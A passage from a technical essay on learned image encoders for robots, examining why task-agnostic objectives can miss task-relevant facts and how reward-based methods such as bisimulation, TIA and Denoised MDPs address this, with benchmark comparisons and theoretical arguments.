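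Once the arm moved, lower error was associated with success. For SmolVLA, one of the models that often failed to start, the correlation between error and success was −0.81 among the attempts it started. SmolVLA and a larger model, π0.5, had nearly the same error over the same number of steps. SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of the attempts it started and 38% of all attempts, while π0.5 succeeded in 73% of each.

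These results come from one task on one arm, usually with ten attempts per policy, and the light was dimmer than during the recordings. But the cause of the failure isn't specific to this arm, because any fixed test set may lack the situations that a robot's own actions lead to.

### When the measure becomes the target

All these correlations describe encoders or policies trained for another purpose. Among these, a good score and good control may go together because both result from something else, such as more varied training data. If engineers train an encoder to raise the score, the score may rise without that common cause, and control may not improve.

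Suppose a task depends only on knowing where objects are, and the state score averages seven groups of variables, one of which is position. Encoder A scores 0.3 on every group, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.7. Across these three, the average predicts success perfectly. Encoder D, trained to maximise the average, scores 0.9 on six groups but only 0.2 on position. Its average is (6 × 0.9 + 0.2)/7 = 0.8, the highest of the four, but it is the worst encoder for the task. Because A, B and C each scored the same on every group, their results could not show which group was responsible for the correlation.

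Changing a single model can improve its score on a general measure while lowering robot success. In HIVE-Bench, moving from the base version of DINOv2 to the largest one lowered the inverse-dynamics error, but success fell. Taking features from a middle layer of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL cut that error on RoboTwin from 0.177 to 0.124, but success fell by 0.7 points. Although this error helps rank different encoders, it didn't predict whether these changes to a single encoder would improve control.

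Xu and colleagues came closer to training on the quality they were measuring. In RoboCasa, they added altered grasping movements to the training data of a model that both predicts outcomes and controls the robot. After 5,000 training steps, the gap between the model's values for original and altered movements had grown from 0.017 to 0.067. But the robot opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, and closed a double door in 23, down from 30, partly because the model had also trained on the actions in the failed movements. After 20,000 steps, most of the lost success had returned, but the gap had shrunk to 0.034.

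State prediction has held up better so far. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* reports that fine-tuning on the state loss together with the policy loss raised success in MetaWorld by 3 to 7 percentage points for all five encoders. This is good evidence that the simulator's state is useful as an additional training signal, but the policy loss could correct the encoder if the state loss pushed it towards useless features. Training first on the state and then on the policy alone also beat ordinary fine-tuning, though by less, and there too the final stage trained the encoder on the task. Testing whether the correlation holds when the score is optimised would require training encoders on the state score alone, freezing them, and measuring how well robots perform with them.

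## What the failures have in common

The state score predicts robot success fairly well because the people who built the simulator had already decided which facts about a scene to record. Task-agnostic objectives contain similar decisions, but these decisions are harder to notice in a formula about pixels, bits or actions. For each objective, the table gives an encoder that reaches the best score and still fails, and an assumption that would rule out that failure.

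| Objective | What it rewards | Bad encoder with the best score | Kind of failure | Assumption that would prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | Redrawing every pixel | Keeps the lighting, drops the distant child | Missing fact | Whatever matters changes many pixels |
| Mutual information | Retaining bits | Encrypts the image | Unreadable fact | The policy can decode any code |
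| Compression (variational autoencoder) | A short total description | Gives every image the same code | Collapse | The decoder can't manage without the code |
| Predictive information | What past and future share | Keeps the wallpaper, drops the person | Missing fact | The most predictable things are the ones that matter |
| Inverse information | Evidence of the last action | Drops the traffic light | Missing fact | Rewards depend only on what the robot can move |
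| Forward information | Predicting what each action leads to | Drops a colour that flashes for one step | Missing fact | Rewards depend on states, not on actions |
| Empowerment | Telling the robot's commands apart | Copies an echo of the commands | Missing fact | Only the robot's effects matter, and no sensor echoes its commands |
| Invariance | Equal output for altered images | Ignores colour | Missing fact | No task depends on what the alterations change |
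| Loss on self-collected views | Low loss wherever the robot looks | Handles only bare corridors | Missing fact | The robot will work where it has been looking |

The entries for reconstruction and predictive information apply when the representation is too small to hold everything. The assumptions for mutual information and compression are about the networks that take the representation as input. The remaining assumptions are claims about what the robot will have to do, even if nobody intended them that way.

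Although a better objective can remove any one of these failures, no objective can produce an encoder that both simplifies its input and works for every possible task.

### Every merger fails some task

Suppose an encoder gives two states, s₁ and s₂, the same representation. Now invent a task in which each attempt starts in one of the two, with equal probability, and lasts one step. Action a₀ earns 1 in s₁, action a₁ earns 1 in s₂, and everything else earns 0. A policy that receives the full state earns 1 every time. A policy that receives the representation has to choose a₀ with the same probability q₀ in both states, and a₁ with the same probability q₁, so on average it earns

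½q₀ + ½q₁ ≤ ½

More training doesn't help, and neither does a memory of earlier images, because there are no earlier images. The colour-blind fruit picker was an example of this.

When a wrong action carries a penalty, a robot that can't tell two cases apart can lose all the reward it would otherwise earn. Suppose driving through a doorway earns 1 if the doorway is empty and −100 if a child is in it, and waiting earns 0. If both cases are equally likely, a robot that can tell them apart averages 0.5, while one that can't does best by always waiting and averages 0.

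Since the construction works for any pair of states, only an encoder that keeps all states distinct can serve all such tasks. The raw image already does this without any learning, provided it determines the state, and so does an encrypted copy of it. Sufficiency for every task is therefore no help in choosing an encoder. An encoder that simplifies the world by treating some states alike can't serve the tasks that depend on the difference between them.

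When a representation has fewer bits than the images it encodes, some different images must share the same representation. A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels takes 32,768 bits, while a representation of 256 numbers with 32 bits each takes 8,192. On average, 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible images share each representation.

### Why forward information can still merge states

The guarantee that Rakelly and colleagues proved for forward information is consistent with this argument, even though some representations that maximise forward information merge states. The guarantee covers rewards for being in a state, while the invented task rewards the action itself. These representations merge two states only if every action has the same results in both, so for any given action, a reward based on the next state is the same in both.

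An encoder can therefore drop any detail that neither persists nor changes what actions do. This is harmful only when a reward depends on both the detail and the action, as when the robot is rewarded for pressing the button that matches the flashing colour.

A household robot could have the same problem. Suppose it holds up an old newspaper and its owner shows a thumb up or a thumb down for a single frame. If the robot throws the paper away, it lands in the bin whichever gesture the owner made, so an encoder trained on images can represent both gestures the same way without losing any forward information. The robot then has to guess which papers to keep. But if the owner visibly protests after a mistake, the next image depends on both the gesture and the action, so encoding the gesture increases forward information. Assuming that rewards depend only on states is therefore a mild restriction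 when the camera can see the consequences of mistakes.

Which states an encoder can merge depends on the tasks it has to serve. If rewards can depend on any combination of state and action, it can't merge any. If rewards depend only on states, it can merge two states whenever every action has the same results in both. If no task depends on colour, it can also merge states that differ only in colour, and if there is only one reward, it can merge all states that share a best action. An engineer can learn from images and motor commands which states lead to the same results, but not whether a task will depend on colour.

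### Any two objects are equally alike

Even if an encoder merges only states that resemble each other, such as two kitchens with different tiles, its designer has to decide what matters in order to judge resemblance. This follows from the ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe published in 1969.

Take n different objects and treat every set of them as a predicate, so that an object satisfies the predicate if it belongs to the set. There are 2ⁿ predicates. A predicate that covers both x and y can include or exclude each of the other n − 2 objects, so the number of predicates that x and y share is

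2ⁿ⁻²

This number is the same for every pair. By this count, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Suppose the objects are an upright cup, a tipped cup and a child in a doorway. There are eight possible predicates, one for each subset of these objects. The two cups share two of them, "is a cup" and the predicate that covers all three objects. The tipped cup and the child also share two, the predicate that covers all three objects and one that covers only those two, which looks contrived unless it is described as "means the robot should stop".

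In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson considers several ways to avoid this result. Blaming infinity doesn't work, since the result already holds for three objects. Blumson argues that many ways of admitting only some predicates as genuine properties also lead to equal similarity. One influential version allows combined properties such as "red and square" but no negative or either-or ones. Each object then has at most one property, so the similarity between any two objects is zero. Blumson concludes that we should keep counting shared properties but weight them by how natural or important they are.

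The theorem also applies to encoders that merge objects, representing them identically. If a task is a rule for which of n objects the robot stops at and which it drives past, then exactly half of the 2ⁿ possible rules treat any given pair of objects differently. A robot whose encoder merges the pair can't follow those rules. If all rules count equally, merging red tiles with blue tiles is as bad as merging an empty doorway with one that has a child in it. Averaging over all tasks therefore doesn't improve on considering the worst one, unless some tasks are given more weight than others.

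Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, finds weights that don't mention a task. The method describes each predicate by a computer program and gives a program of length L the weight

e^(−βL)

When β is near 0, long and short programs count almost equally, and all objects become equally similar, as in the theorem. When β is large, only the shortest programs matter, and two objects are similar if a short program can turn a description of one into a description of the other. Some pairs of objects are then more similar than others, but this assumes that simple properties are the important ones. "Has a poster on the wall" is about as simple as "has a wet-floor sign", so a robot would still need another reason to treat the sign as more important.

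In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Satosi Watanabe later proved a general theorem that also covers a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the puzzle, an emerald is "grue" if someone examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. All the emeralds examined before that date are both green and grue, so we can't tell from the observations which word to use to predict the colour of the next one.

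### Two sets of factors behind the same images

Some researchers hoped to avoid choosing what matters by giving each factor that varies in the images, such as an object's position or its colour, its own number. A later policy could read the numbers it needs from this *disentangled* representation. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that images alone can't identify the factors.

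Let z be a list of at least two independent factors, so that p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere each entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z.

Bell curves give a simple example. Let z₁ be a cup's position and z₂ the brightness of the room, both independent and with a standard bell-curve distribution. Now define

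u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ are also independent, and each has the same bell-curve distribution. One program could draw z₁ and z₂ and render an image from them. Another could draw u₁ and u₂, work out the position and brightness from them, and render the image in the same way. Any given image is equally likely under both programs, so unlabelled data can't show which program made the images, however much of it there is. But a representation that separates z₁ from z₂ mixes u₁ with u₂.

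We prefer position and brightness because we move cups and switch on lights. The mixed representation contains the same information, and in this example a linear map could undo the mixing. But f can be nonlinear, and the policy may then have to learn to undo the mixing, as with the shuffled distances.

Locatello and colleagues also tested how disentanglement methods behave in practice. They trained six variants of the variational autoencoder on seven sets of simple images, such as coloured shapes and toy cars, with six strengths of the added penalty and 50 random seeds each, for a total of 12,600 models. All used the same network design. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement, all of which need either many labels for the true factors or the program that generated the images.

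The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in these scores, and the objective and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%, and a bad setting with a lucky seed often beat a good setting with an unlucky one. Metrics that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and the ELBO, didn't reliably identify the good models.

The researchers also used labels to choose settings, then applied those settings elsewhere. When the images and the measure of disentanglement stayed the same, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. That fell to 59.3% on different images, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure changed too.

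This is strong evidence that these losses don't determine the representation, although the runs didn't all end with the same loss, so they can't all have been optimal. The experiment is less informative about whether disentanglement would help a robot. Better-disentangled models didn't reliably need fewer labelled examples, but Locatello and colleagues caution that few of their models were well disentangled.

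The theorem also doesn't settle what happens with real images. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that the theorem ignores any structure real images may have, and that some models may naturally learn z instead of f(z). Locatello and colleagues see more promise in data that show change over time or the results of interventions, and a robot has both. When a robot pushes the cup, it changes z₁ but not z₂, which gives it evidence for the first set of factors that it couldn't get from a collection of photographs.

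### Most possible tasks never arise

All these arguments treat every possible task as equally worth serving. An older set of results in machine learning, the *no-free-lunch theorems*, has the same weakness. In one version, from 1996, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no labellings. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) explains that, as a result, a method that learns purely from data must have an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some conclusions over others, which determines where it does well or badly.

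Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) object in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the average is over problems nobody has. Almost all possible labellings are random noise. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of them can be compressed by k bits, so at most about one in 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits. Real datasets can be compressed far more than that. The images that share a representation are also mostly noise that no camera will ever record, so merging two of these noise images does no harm.

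Goldblum and colleagues add that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data on topics such as flight delays into images and trained vision networks on them. Although neighbouring pixels had no special relationship, the networks compressed the labels well enough to guarantee better-than-chance predictions on new data. Language models assigned higher probability to simpler number sequences, even with untrained, random weights.

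This is a good answer to the claim that every problem needs its own learner, but a weaker answer to the problem of choosing an encoder, because the learners in these experiments had labels. A preference for simple rules only has to make the right rule one of the candidates, and the labels then pick it out. Without labels, training determines what the encoder keeps before anyone specifies what matters. The poster and the wet-floor sign are both simple, so if the representation doesn't have room for every simple fact, simplicity alone won't decide between them.

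Besides being simple, robot tasks take place among solid objects that stay where they are unless something moves them, and they serve human purposes. A robot is therefore much more likely to have to find a cup than to count the specks in a floor tile. An objective that favours objects over specks could suit nearly every robot, even if it is wrong for some conceivable task.

### How much to assume about unknown tasks

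A recent dispute over image encoders depends on this difference between possible and likely tasks. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue in *LeJEPA* that if nothing is known about the later tasks, a dataset's representations should follow an *isotropic* Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Part of their proof concerns linear probes trained with a penalty on large weights. Such a probe misses a fraction λ/(v + λ) of an effect along a direction with variance v, where λ is the penalty strength per example.

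When λ is 0.2 and two directions each have variance 1, the probe misses 17% of the effect whichever direction the task depends on. If the same total variance is split into 1.8 and 0.2, the probe misses 10% when the task depends on the first direction and 50% when it depends on the second. The equal split is better in the worst case, and also on average if both directions are equally likely to matter. But if the first direction matters in more than five tasks out of six, the unequal split is better on average.

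*MM-LeJEPA* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. The best distribution depends on a matrix W, which describes how strongly later tasks are expected to vary along each direction, and LeJEPA's isotropic distribution follows when W is the same in all directions. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) also calls isotropy a symmetry assumption, and derives how much worse the result is when isotropy is assumed even though the structure of the tasks is known.

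*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) argues that natural tasks have structure, so objectives shouldn't be designed for the worst case. It also reports that LeJEPA's encoders don't produce the isotropic features they are trained toward. LeJEPA's penalty accepted 90% of test batches that filled only 32 of 64 dimensions.

They then compared penalties on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. With LeJEPA's penalty, a linear probe reached 78.92% accuracy. A penalty that enforced the Gaussian more closely raised this to 79.98%. Accuracy rose to 81.00% when they dropped the Gaussian's requirement that a representation's length be independent of its direction. On the full ImageNet collection, their final method matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. The Gaussian, supposedly the ideal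 distribution, was evidently too strict for naming objects in photographs. However, their method still spreads the directions evenly, so the comparison doesn't test whether favouring some directions would help.

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) optimizes average performance over many tasks, a compromise between optimizing for the worst case and for a named task. *Successor features* let a robot work out a policy for a new reward without further training, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. Ollivier finds that the same features are best on average for three broad families of tasks: reaching a random goal, random rewards everywhere, and a few rewards scattered at random.

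This is encouraging because an engineer doesn't have to guess which of the three families the robot will face. But the result assumes that the robot's behaviour stays close to a reference policy. Random goals and rewards also give no extra weight to the states people care about most, such as a child in the doorway.

### What would count as good enough

Many engineers would accept the theorems and still use generic objectives, because they only need an objective that works when combined with a suitable network and suitable data, which supply the missing assumptions. The theorems don't refute this view, since they require assumptions but don't specify where these must come from. Tschannen and colleagues found something similar for mutual information. The design of the encoder and the form of the estimate explained success better than mutual information itself.

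Balestriero and LeCun trained more than 60 network designs with LeJEPA, an example of this approach, and their best encoder reached 79% on ImageNet with a linear probe. They also report that the training loss correlates strongly with the probe's accuracy, which would let engineers choose between training runs without labels. But Das and Chaudhari found that accuracy on ImageNet-100 varied by up to 7.7 points depending on the weight of the penalty, so engineers still have to tune that weight.

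Balestriero and LeCun trained encoders only on galaxy images, and these encoders did better on such images than DINOv2 and DINOv3, which had learned from vastly larger collections of ordinary photographs. The objective needed no change for astronomy, but choosing to train on galaxy images already specified much of the task.

The dispute is then about how widely one set of assumptions can serve. A fair test would be to freeze one encoder and fix all settings before other people choose the tasks. The tasks should include tiny targets, signals that the robot can't influence and signs that never move. If the frozen encoder scored within a few points of encoders trained for each task, and retraining it with other random seeds changed little, bad maximisers would be mostly a theoretical worry. If encoders with equal scores kept differing on ordinary tasks, or if more data didn't close the gap,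 that would count against the generic view.

The results so far are mixed. DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings, although rewards helped to train its encoder. DINOv3 learned from about twelve times as many images as DINOv2 but led to worse robot policies.

Such a test should also report rare cases separately, because a high average can hide failures in them, as it did for the colour-blind fruit picker. A trial may also miss rare cases entirely. If a child stands in the doorway on one trip in a thousand, a trial of 100 trips has a 90% chance of including no such trip.

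## Adding the task to the objective: what it repairs and what it does not

An encoder that merges states has to fail some conceivable task, so an engineer who knows something about the likely tasks can use that knowledge to choose which states the encoder merges. The engineer can put weights on many possible tasks or, more restrictively, design the encoder to keep only the information that one reward depends on.

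### Four ways to bring in a task

The loosest way is to optimise for a family of tasks. Let J_r(f) be the largest expected total reward that a policy can get under reward r when it sees only the output of encoder f, and let p(r) be the probability of that reward. The engineer looks for the encoder with the highest

Σ_r p(r) J_r(f)

Suppose the representation has room for the wet-floor sign or the poster but not both, and each is equally valuable when a task depends on it. If one task in 20 depends on the sign and one in 1,000 on the poster, the sign adds fifty times as much to the sum. The designer has to guess how often each kind of task comes up, but doesn't have to name the robot's task. However, a fact with a value of 1 in 90% of tasks adds 0.9 to the sum, while a fact with a value of 5 in the other 10% adds only 0.5, so maximizing the average can leave out facts needed only in rare,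 serious cases.

*Reward prediction* uses the recorded rewards of one task. A small network R̂ estimates the reward from the representation and the action, and training lowers

(R̂(f(o), a) − r)²

A representation trained to predict only the immediate reward can keep too little information. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a humanoid rewarded for moving forward. Its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the next movement may require the pose of the whole body. Similarly, a car's encoder trained this way could drop the colour of the traffic light. One remedy is to include later rewards in the objective. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes RePo, a method that maximises the mutual information between the representation and all future rewards while minimising the information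 the representation keeps about the image. This is an information bottleneck with the future rewards as Y.

*Bisimulation* treats two states as alike if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to states that are themselves alike, with the same probabilities. Since exact equality is rare, researchers use a distance:

d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ [ (1 − c) |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c W(P(·|s₁, a), P(·|s₂, a)) ]

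Here R is the reward, P gives the probabilities of the next states, and c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. W is the average distance, measured by d itself, that probability has to move to turn one distribution over next states into the other.

With c = 0.9, this formula makes the encoder keep the traffic light's color. A car that has crossed on green earns 1, and one that has crossed on red earns 0. If both then reach the same place, these two states are 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 apart. Before the car crosses, the rewards are equal but the next states are 0.1 apart, so red and green are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 apart. Two kitchens that differ only in their tiles are 0 apart, as are two corridors that differ only in a poster. Forward information would have required the encoder to keep the poster. Hutter's reward coding had a similar aim, but used code lengths instead of distances.

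*Value equivalence* asks for less. A model only has to satisfy

E_model[r + γ v(s′)] = E_world[r + γ v(s′)]

in every state, for every policy in a chosen set and every value function v in another chosen set. If γ is 0.9, a state that pays 9 now and nothing later has the same value as one that pays 10 a step later, so a model may merge them, while bisimulation keeps them apart. The choice of policies matters. Suppose a cup is on the left or the right and grasping it earns 10. If the set contains only a policy that always reaches towards the cup, both states are worth 10 and the model may merge them. Adding a policy that always reaches left separates them, because it earns 10 in one and 0 in the other.

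The planning systems MuZero and TD-MPC learn models that predict rewards and values instead of images. Fu and colleagues caution that value predictions can be an unstable training signal, because the targets usually come from the network's own earlier estimates.

### Deep bisimulation among distractors

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the bisimulation distance into a loss for camera images. For pairs of recorded states with representations z₁ and z₂ and rewards r₁ and r₂, their method, deep bisimulation for control, lowers

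( ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W₂(P̂₁, P̂₂) )²

where P̂₁ and P̂₂ are the predicted distributions of the next representations and W₂ is a version of W that is easy to compute for bell curves. Taking the maximum over all actions is impractical for images, so the loss uses the actions the robot took. The distance therefore depends on the current policy.

They tested deep bisimulation on simulated robots from the Control Suite with three kinds of background. On plain backgrounds, a reconstruction-based method generally did best. When coloured circles drifted behind the robot, deep bisimulation kept its performance while the other methods began to decline, and with natural videos it did substantially better than they did. An encoder trained with the circles also worked with videos.

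In a simulated highway drive among 20 other vehicles, the car drove an average of 179 metres with deep bisimulation and 123 metres with a policy trained directly on the images. With DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict the reward and the next representation, it averaged 107 metres. But DeepMDP had the least violent crashes, with an average intensity of 1,958 against 2,673 for deep bisimulation.

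*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) re-examined five such methods in 370 combinations of task and noise. DeepMDP was a strong competitor, and greyscale videos, the usual distractor in earlier work, added little difficulty. When only the distance loss trained the encoder, it did little to filter out distractors. The published code for deep bisimulation also includes losses for predicting rewards and next representations, which may account for much of the method's success. The evidence that rewards help to filter out distractors is therefore better than the evidence that this particular distance does.

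### Separating signal from noise

Fu and colleagues kept reconstruction but tried to stop the background from using up the representation's capacity. They had trained Dreamer, the predecessor of DreamerV2, in three sizes on a running robot. Size hardly mattered when the background was simple, but larger models did better when it was complex, which suggests that the smaller ones had used their capacity on the background.

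Their method, *Task Informed Abstractions* (TIA), trains two world models together. The task model has to predict the reward. The distractor model has to redraw the image as well as it can, while an adversarial loss removes anything from which a network could predict the reward. A learned mask M combines their two pictures, ô⁺ and ô⁻, pixel by pixel:

ô = M ô⁺ + (1 − M) ô⁻

The policy receives only the task model's representation. In a test with coloured blocks, Dreamer often mistook a distractor for the block it had to move, while TIA isolated the right block and the goal. TIA also beat Dreamer and deep bisimulation on robot tasks with natural videos in the background. But the separation needs informative rewards. Early in training, when rewards are sparse and noisy, the distractor model can take over the reconstruction, leaving the task model without information the policy needs.

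In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) classify information by whether the robot can control it and whether it affects the reward. If the task is to let in sunlight, the curtain is controllable and relevant, a bird that the curtain scares away is controllable but irrelevant, the weather is relevant but uncontrollable, and a distant plane is neither. They aim to keep only information that is both controllable and relevant, which here is the curtain.

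Dropping the weather is safe if the reward is a sum, r_x(x) + r_y(y), where x is what the robot controls and y evolves by itself, because the robot's actions then have no effect on r_y(y). A traffic light doesn't fit this form. Going on green and stopping on red earn a total of 2, while going on red and stopping on green earn 0. If the reward were a sum of one part for the car and one for the light, both pairs would contain the same four terms and their totals would be equal. The colour therefore has to stay in x. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* argues that the method tends to overlook uncontrollable factors that influence the reward. The formula doesn't require ignoring the light, but an imperfectly trained model could still classify it as noise.

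The table shows average scores over three Control Suite tasks, out of 1,000.

| Images | Denoised MDP | TIA | Dreamer | Deep bisimulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 801 | 770 | 849 | 297 |
| Video background | 598 | 407 | 228 | 188 |
| Video and noisy sensor | 563 | 261 | 212 | 80 |
| Video and shaking camera | 254 | 152 | 99 | 68 |

Task information helped most when there was something to filter out, and on plain images Dreamer still did best. A method trained on randomly cropped images reached 390 with the shaking camera, probably because cropping had already trained it to ignore such shifts. Even a method that uses rewards can fail to separate signal from noise. In one case that Wang, Du and colleagues show, TIA treated the robot's position as noise and the background as signal.

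### Three systems from 2026

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) puts a mask of 8 by 8 patches in front of DreamerV3's encoder. The mask is trained to admit few patches while keeping those that help predict the robot's last action, and the model reconstructs only the admitted patches. With random video frames as background, TaskSense averaged 490.2 over six tasks, compared with 397.0 for DreamerV3. On plain backgrounds the average fell from 777.3 to 708.4, mostly because one robot's running score dropped from 723.9 to 474.0. Islam and Huber acknowledge that they equate what helps predict actions with what matters for the task, so TaskSense, like inverse information, can miss things that matter for the task but don't help predict actions.

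StarWM also selects regions of the image. Its default version favours regions that help predict the action or that look alike in successive frames. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues compared this version with StarWM-R, which adds reward prediction, on two tasks where the robot doesn't directly control the important object.

| Object | Background | StarWM | StarWM-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed target (Reacher) | Random frames | 690 | 657 |
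| Fixed target (Reacher) | Continuous video | 391 | 789 |
| Tethered ball | Random frames | 98 | 303 |
| Tethered ball | Continuous video | 114 | 304 |

With random frames in the background, the target was the most stable thing in the image apart from the robot, so the default version kept it. A continuous video is also stable, and the default version kept the video instead of the target. It lost the ball in front of either background because the ball moves. Adding reward doubled the score for the target in front of a continuous video and roughly tripled the scores for the ball, although the ball scores were still poor at about 300 out of 1,000. This is direct evidence that reward can provide a distinction that images and actions don't determine. Byrd and colleagues, who separate controllable from uncontrollable content without rewards, acknowledge that their method couldn't capture something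 that hides the task from view.

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) keeps all four kinds of information that Wang, Du and colleagues distinguished, but sorts them into separate groups. It does this by re-encoding the output of a frozen encoder trained by reconstruction. Two groups receive the robot's action, and two have to predict the reward. All four together must still reproduce the original representation, so a traffic light belongs in the group for relevant information that the robot can't control.

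On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, CausalDreamer averaged 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, against 0.175 for the model it started from. On six altered versions of these tasks, it averaged 0.307 against 0.246. It scored higher than the original model when the background or the object changed, but lower in all three altered mazes. In four new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than random actions. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain on familiar tasks, since a model with the same amount of extra training but no sorting scored 0.167 on half as many runs. But all these scores are low, and Jha and colleagues report no significance tests.

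### When no reward arrives

Suppose the household robot earns a reward only for delivering a cup and hasn't delivered one yet, so every recorded reward is 0. If the encoder collapses and gives all images the same representation, all three terms in the deep bisimulation loss are 0, and the loss is at its minimum. The policy then can't tell the kitchen from the hall, which makes the robot less likely to ever deliver a cup and get the reward that would train the encoder to distinguish them.

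Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, analyse this failure. For the policy-dependent distance, with weight c_R on the reward and c_T on the future, they prove that

largest distance ≤ c_R/(1 − c_T) × largest difference in expected reward

If the current policy gets the same reward in every state, every distance between states is 0, even if another policy would get more. The original definition avoids this by considering every action in every state, but a robot can't compute the distances it defines from data in which nobody has reached a reward.

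Rare rewards cause a milder form of the problem. When transitions are deterministic, the average distance between two states equals the average difference in their rewards times the same factor. With c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.9, the average distance is 5 if half of the visited states earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, but only about 0.2 if 1% of them earn 1.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong made a pole-balancing task harder by shrinking the range of angles that earns a reward to 1% of its usual size. A standard algorithm without bisimulation solved the task, but deep bisimulation struggled. Its representations grew without limit instead of collapsing, and capping their size fixed that. In a pole-swinging task with sparse rewards and video backgrounds, deep bisimulation made no progress.

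The improved method adds the cap, a curiosity reward for prediction errors and an inverse-dynamics loss, and it did significantly better than deep bisimulation on the Control Suite tasks tested. But the curiosity reward and the inverse-dynamics loss are task-agnostic objectives, so they bring back the problems of the noisy television and the traffic light. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) bases a form of bisimulation on controllability instead of reward. This removes the need for rewards, but it also loses the information they give about things the robot can't control.

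### The next task and the wrong reward

A representation fitted to one reward can serve another if both depend on the same facts. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues trained an encoder on a walking robot, froze it, and successfully used it to train new policies for standing and running. They point out that the same encoder wouldn't work for picking up objects, since walking doesn't require representing them. Similarly, the encoder of a household robot that has only vacuumed may represent a table the same way whether or not it has a cup on it, in which case further training on top of that encoder can't teach the robot to fetch the cup.

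Mistakes in the reward have a similar effect. Suppose an engineer rewards the robot for delivering cups but forgets to penalise spilled tea. If tipped and upright cups otherwise behave alike, bisimulation allows the encoder to give them the same representation. If it does, adding the penalty later and retraining only the policy won't help, because the policy's input doesn't show which cups are tipped. If the encoder had kept the difference, retraining the policy with the corrected reward would have been enough.

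The highway experiment shows how much can depend on the weight given to impacts. The reward was the distance covered in metres, minus a small steering penalty, minus 0.0001 for each newton-second of impact. Bringing a 70-kilogram pedestrian up to a car's speed of 20 metres per second takes 1,400 newton-seconds, so hitting one would reduce the reward by 0.14, the same as losing 14 centimetres of progress. The simulated road had only vehicles and barriers to hit, which also stop the car and so limit the distance it covers. On a road with pedestrians, the same reward would give nearly equal values to driving down a clear lane and driving down one with a person in it.

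Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong bound the error in a policy's estimated value, and their bound includes a term for errors in the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.9 and c_T = 0.9, a reward error of 0.01 allows a worst-case value error of 2, where the maximum possible value is 10. They also warn that removing information that seems unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the robot hasn't seen.

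### The case for a broad encoder and later fine-tuning

These problems are a good reason to train a broad encoder without a task and adapt it once the task is known. Images without rewards are plentiful, and rare rewards can't make such an encoder collapse. It can also serve several tasks, and if a reward turns out to be wrong, engineers can return to the original encoder instead of starting again.

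There is good evidence that this can work. DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on reconstruction, and fine-tuning made DINOv3 much more useful to robot policies in one set of tasks. CausalDreamer adds task information to a frozen, broadly trained encoder. Jha and colleagues also cite Causal-JEPA, which starts from frozen DINOv2 features and hides whole objects during training, so the model has to infer what the hidden objects are doing from the visible ones. This raised planning success on Push-T from 60.67% to 88.67%. The frozen features already contained enough information for the better result, so the encoder wasn't what limited the weaker model.

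Encoders shaped by a reward can also adapt to a new task. Wang, Du and colleagues fine-tuned several encoders to estimate the joint positions of a robot arm, and their reward-shaped encoder was the most accurate across many training set sizes. But this second task was easy for their method because the arm's position was already relevant to the original reward.

Fine-tuning restores missing information only if representing it reduces the training loss on the new data. If those data contain no child in a doorway, fine-tuning can't teach the robot to stop for one, and it may weaken information the broad encoder had kept, as it did with the object's position in most of the encoders adapted in HIVE-Bench. A broad encoder is the better choice when the representation is large, the later tasks are uncertain and the fine-tuning data include the serious cases. Including task information from the start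 is more useful when the representation is small, the background is busy and the task is settled.

### Writing down what must survive

With either approach, engineers can specify what the encoder has to preserve separately from the loss that trains it. A specification of this kind names a distinction, the tasks that depend on it and the reader that has to use it, and gives a test. For the household robot, part of it might look like this:

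| Distinction | Task | Reader | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child or no child in the doorway | Any driving | Driving policy | Add only the child; the robot must stop |
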